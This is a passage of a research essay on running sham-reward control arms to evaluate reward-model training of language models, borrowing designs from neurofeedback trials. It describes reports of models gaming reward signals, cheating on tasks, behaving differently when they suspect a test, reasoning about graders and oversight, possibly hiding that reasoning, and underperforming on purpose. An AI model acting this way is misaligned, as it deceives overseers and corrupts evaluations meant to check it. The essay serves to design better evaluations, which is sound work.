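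3. Trainees behave in the final test as they would outside it.
4. What happens to the trainees in one trial will happen to others.
5. Experiments with random rewards show how a sham arm would behave when the active arm trains on a reward model.

If all five held, a developer could run a neurofeedback trial on a language model and interpret the result in the usual way. Each has problems, though they are often easier to fix in a model than in a child.

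### 1. What the sham arm removes

Children in a sham arm probably improve through some mixture of encouragement, expectation and natural recovery. None of these affects a language model. A model's saved weights will get the same score a year later, apart from random variation in sampling, so comparing a trained copy with the untrained one already rules out natural recovery. A neurofeedback trial needs an untreated group to do this.

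Comparing a trained model with its sham arm removes the effect of the updates themselves. The random-reward experiments by Shao and colleagues suggest that updates carrying no information about right answers can strengthen a useful habit, such as working in Python, or teach the model to format its answers as a test requires.

Subtracting the sham arm's result works whatever the non-specific effect consists of, which is why a sham arm is worth running. But non-specific effects are mostly helpful in neurofeedback trials, whereas in models they can be very harmful. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay and colleagues (2026) trained models to generate sequences in a small artificial setting. Random rewards on a broad mix of prompts made the models' output more random and badly damaged their abilities. They conclude that the effect of random rewards depends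 entirely on the prompts. The prompts clearly matter a great deal, but "entirely" seems too strong, since Mao and colleagues got different gains from two copies of OLMo trained on the same answers and rewards.

Damage of this kind would inflate the target difference, so a developer should report the untrained model's score alongside those of the two arms.

Reward training seems to have done little harm to the yoked copies in Schulz's button game, because they later learned a new task about as fast as copies with no reward training. But every update in that experiment also included an ordinary supervised step on a second game, which may have kept the copies stable. Training on a reward model usually involves a much wider range of prompts, so models trained that way may not be as stable.

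### 2. Improvement and gaming in the same model

Neurofeedback researchers are still asking whether the feedback has any specific effect on ADHD symptoms. A blinded estimate of the effect is only 0.04 standard deviations, so there is little to separate into parts. By contrast, training on a reward model often changes a model a great deal, and the change can include both real improvement and gaming of the reward signal.

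Suppose a reward model gives higher scores to thorough, confident answers. Training a language model on those scores helps it summarise reports, but also teaches it to stop answering "I don't know" when it lacks a fact. The figures below are invented.

| Task | Proxy difference | Good answers, sham | Good answers, active | Target difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 1.5 | 50% | 66% | 16 |
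| Factual questions | 1.5 | 50% | 42% | −8 |
| Average | 1.5 | 50% | 54% | 4 |

A developer who sees only the average in the bottom row will report a modest success. That average combines a large benefit on one task with harmful signal gaming on the other, and the reward-model scores can't be used to tell the two apart because they rose equally on both tasks.

The average also depends on the test's mix of questions. If factual questions make up 80% of what users ask, the average effect across those questions is 0.2 × 16 − 0.8 × 8, or −3.2 points. Training lowers the average score once more than two-thirds of the questions are factual.

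Something similar happened during the development of *Rufus-Air*, the openly published training recipe. When its developers trained on prompts from the HelpSteer3 dataset, the reward rose slowly while scientific reasoning and instruction following got worse. They used prompts from another dataset for the final model. Without a sham arm, we can't tell whether the model learned to score higher on the reward model at the expense of its reasoning or whether any training on those prompts would have done the same damage.

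The remedy is to choose the tasks in advance and report each one separately. This is much easier with models than with people, because both arms can answer the same prompts and a judge can compare the two answers side by side. A child can't go through a trial twice from the same starting point, once with real feedback and once with a sham.

With 20 separate results, one is likely to look significant by chance. A single answer can also mix gaming with improvement, as when a summary covers more of the report but invents a figure. Scoring accuracy and coverage separately would catch this, but only if somebody thought to check for invented figures.

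### 3. Models that suspect a test

A neurofeedback trial can keep children from knowing which arm they are in. A copy of a language model has no information about its arm either, and no hopes about the treatment that could distort its answers. But the final test poses a difficulty, because recent models often infer that they are probably being tested.

*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, reports that several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add in the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that some are weakening faster than they expected. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs of one pre-release test, according to 凤凰网's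 Chinese news report on the findings, *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026). Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that an evaluator was reading it.

*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) distinguishes between noticing a test and behaving differently because of it. Anthropic examined Mythos 5.2's internal activity during a behavioural audit and judged that awareness of the test had shaped a real choice in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three other recent models. The post criticises Anthropic for saying little about how large the changes in behaviour were or whether they made the model look better or worse.

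Models that suspect they are being tested don't always look better. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in comparable real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling it what the evaluation measured changed the results substantially, in opposite directions depending on whether the stated objective was right or wrong.

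A quick experiment on Claude Fable 5.2 may be compatible with this finding, although it seems at first to contradict it. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added a line to one task saying it belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour, and the model's rate of cheating fell from 34% to 7%. The same line reduced the earlier Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%. But the line also hints at what the benchmark measures, which could reconcile the two findings. The result comes from a single task and a few days' work, and the post calls it very tentative. Fable 5.2 still cheated on another task whose flaws were accidental, so it may have become better at recognising traps without becoming much more honest.

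If both arms are equally suspicious and react in the same way, subtracting one result from the other cancels most of the distortion. But the arms may differ, because training can increase suspicion. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) reports that, over part of the reward training of OpenAI's o3 model, the share of alignment-test responses in which the model mentioned being in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although it had not trained on alignment tests. Sham copies would probably learn less of this habit, because their rewards don't depend on their answers and so they gain nothing by working out what a grader rewards.

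If active copies recognise tests more often than sham copies, they can appear more honest without behaving any differently outside tests. Suppose copies in both arms cheat in 34% of runs when they don't recognise a test and 7% when they do. If sham copies recognise the test in 2% of runs and active copies in 20.6%, the sham copies will cheat in about 33.5% of runs and the active copies in about 28.4%, a difference of about 5 percentage points. These figures come from different models, so they illustrate the problem but don't estimate its size.

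The danger looks smaller for ordinary tests of ability. In the o3 study, the model never mentioned being in an alignment test on capability tasks, though it did reason more about graders and oversight in general. Recognising a test can make a model appear more honest than it is, but it can't help the model solve mathematics problems beyond its ability. The model could still underperform on purpose.

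One reply is to make the outcome measure look like ordinary use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, from OpenAI, describes a method that uses real conversations, stripped of identifying details, to simulate the release of a new model. Schoen and Nitishinskaya found explicit reasoning about graders or oversight in only about 0.03% of the ChatGPT turns they sampled from real traffic. Both arms could continue the same conversations, and judges could compare the results.

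Developers can also measure the distortion by testing every copy with and without a line revealing the test's purpose, and checking whether the difference between the arms changes. A neurofeedback researcher can't do this with the same people, because they would remember the purpose once they learned it. Reading a model's written reasoning is a weaker check. On one o3 test about falsifying records, reasoning about oversight fell from 54.9% of samples late in reward training to 2.7% in the released model. The researchers could not yet tell whether the model had stopped thinking about oversight or only stopped writing about it.

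### 4. Counting runs instead of answers

Because people differ, the sample size in a neurofeedback trial is the number of participants. A reward-model test should likewise count trained copies of the model rather than their answers, even though the copies start out identical. A developer who tested one active copy and one sham copy on 10,000 prompts would get a very narrow margin of error, but only for those two copies. The test would be little help in predicting what would happen if the developer trained another pair, just as measuring one child in each arm 10,000 times would be little help in predicting the results for other children.

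In the button game, Schulz therefore counted each of the eight pairs as one observation, and the active copy did better in all of them. If control over the rewards made no difference, either copy would be equally likely to do better in each pair, and the chance of the same copy doing better in all eight would be 2 / 2⁸, or 0.0078. With five pairs that chance is 0.0625, so even a unanimous result would miss the usual 0.05 threshold.

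Those eight pairs all came from one starting model, which could have been unusual. Schulz therefore trained eight new starting models, ran three pairs from each, and treated each starting model as a single observation. The benefit of spreading the pairs out follows from the formula for the standard error:

standard error = √( a² / M + b² / (M × R) )

Here M is the number of starting models, R is the number of pairs from each, a is how much the effect varies between starting models, and b is how much it varies between pairs from the same one. Suppose a is 4 points and b is 3 points. With 24 pairs from one starting model, the standard error is about 4.0 points. With the same number of training runs divided into three pairs from each of eight starting models, it is about 1.5 points.

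Schulz's eight starting models all came from Qwen3-0.6B and differed only in a short period of training. Results can change much more between model families. Mao and colleagues found that random rewards began to produce large gains later in the training of OLMo-3 than of OLMo-2. Their effect remained weak in every version of the small model SmolLM2 that the team tested. Results also depend on the task. At one early point in OLMo-2's training, correct rewards could raise its score to 97.5% on questions about invented facts but only to 8.5% on arithmetic.

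Signal gaming also varies between model families. *Checking the Checkers* notes that Llama-3.1-8B resisted reward hacking even after researchers had primed it to hack, unlike Qwen models of a similar size. A weak model may also fail to exploit a faulty reward because it never produces the kind of answer that triggers the fault. A developer who sees no gaming in a small model could therefore still find it in a larger one.

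A clinical trial has to predict what will happen to future patients, whereas a developer often only needs to know whether a reward model improves the one model that the company plans to release. In that case, the starting model is fixed, and several pairs of training runs from it are enough. The main obstacle is that repeating the full training of a leading model eight times would be extremely expensive. Shorter runs are a reasonable compromise, but they can miss gaming of the reward model that appears only with longer training.

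Models can be copied exactly, which answers much of Church's objection to yoked animals and allows experiments that no clinic could run. A developer could train a model on real scores for 800 updates, then split it into two copies and switch one to shuffled scores. If both copies then improved equally, the later real scores would have contributed nothing detectable. The German trial of adults with ADHD made a similar switch, but researchers could not return its participants to the midpoint to try the alternative.

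Researchers can also read a model's weights. Before his copies began the later task, Schulz built a mathematical approximation of each one from its starting answers and its Jacobian, a matrix of how small changes to the weights would change the answers. Across the four target sequences, the approximations predicted that the active copies would gain between 3.08 and 5.39 points more than their twins. The actual advantages were between 3.27 and 5.39 points. When Schulz used the starting model's Jacobian for both twins in a pair, the predicted advantage almost disappeared, which suggests that the advantage came from how training moved the answers and not from the starting answers themselves.

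This is more than neurofeedback researchers can learn from electrodes on a scalp. But these were tiny models playing a game with four possible answers, and the method predicts how fast a model will learn, not whether it has learned to game a reward model. It will probably be some time before anyone can tell that from the weights of a large model.

### 5. Evidence from mathematics

Most experiments with random rewards use problems that a program can mark. Mao and colleagues went beyond arithmetic to Python programming and questions about invented facts, but those also have checkable answers. None of their experiments used a learned reward model, and there are several reasons to expect different results with one.

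The tasks are different. Leaked answers may explain part of Qwen's gain on MATH-500, but a request to plan a project has no single answer for a model to memorise. Answer format may also matter less, because a judge doesn't need to find the answer in a box. Both differences would make the non-specific gain smaller. The wider range of prompts could even turn it into a loss, as in the experiments by Clay and colleagues.

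The starting models also differ. Mao and colleagues excluded versions of OLMo that had been through post-training, the later stages in which developers teach a model to follow instructions, because rewards from those stages would have made the results harder to interpret. But developers usually apply reward models to post-trained models. These may gain little from training that makes their usual responses more likely, since earlier training has already done that.

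The closest evidence on learned rewards probably comes from *Two Minds Better Than One* (2025), which trained one reward model on clean preference data and another on data with 30% of the labels randomly flipped. It then trained a language model with each and used a separate reward model to judge quality. The language model trained on clean rewards had a win rate of 74.3%, compared with 48.7% for the one trained on noisy rewards, whose quality also declined late in training.

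Information in the rewards evidently mattered a good deal here, unlike in the experiments where coin flips improved Qwen almost as much as correct rewards. But the noisy reward model was not a sham. If a share p of people prefer answer A to answer B, and researchers flip a share f of the labels, the share of labels favouring A becomes

f + (1 − 2f) × p

Flipping 30% of the labels turns an 80% preference into a 62% preference. The lead over an even split shrinks from 30 points to 12, so the noisy data keeps 40% of the original signal.

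The language model trained on noisy rewards also moved further from its starting point than the one trained on clean rewards. Rewards assigned by coin flip would probably have kept it closer. A faulty reward model gives the same answer the same score every time, so a language model can learn what the faults reward and keep moving in that direction. Experiments with coin-flip rewards can't measure how much harm this does.

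Flipping half the labels at random would produce a true sham. The reward model could learn nothing about quality from them, but it would still score answers consistently, so a language model could learn to increase its rewards, which it can't do with shuffled scores. By chance, such a reward model might give higher scores to answers with a feature that correlates with quality, such as a sensible length, so a developer would need to train several. Flipping smaller shares of the labels would show how the target difference grows as the rewards become more informative.

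Schulz suggests a related experiment in which developers randomly reassign the rewards for a growing share of the prompts in a real training run. He predicts that the model will learn its next task more slowly as that share rises. The same runs could show how much of the current improvement depends on the scores. Random reassignment adds noise that the model can't learn to exploit, whereas flipped labels build lasting errors into the reward model, so running both would help show how much harm comes from missing information and how much from the model gaming the signal.
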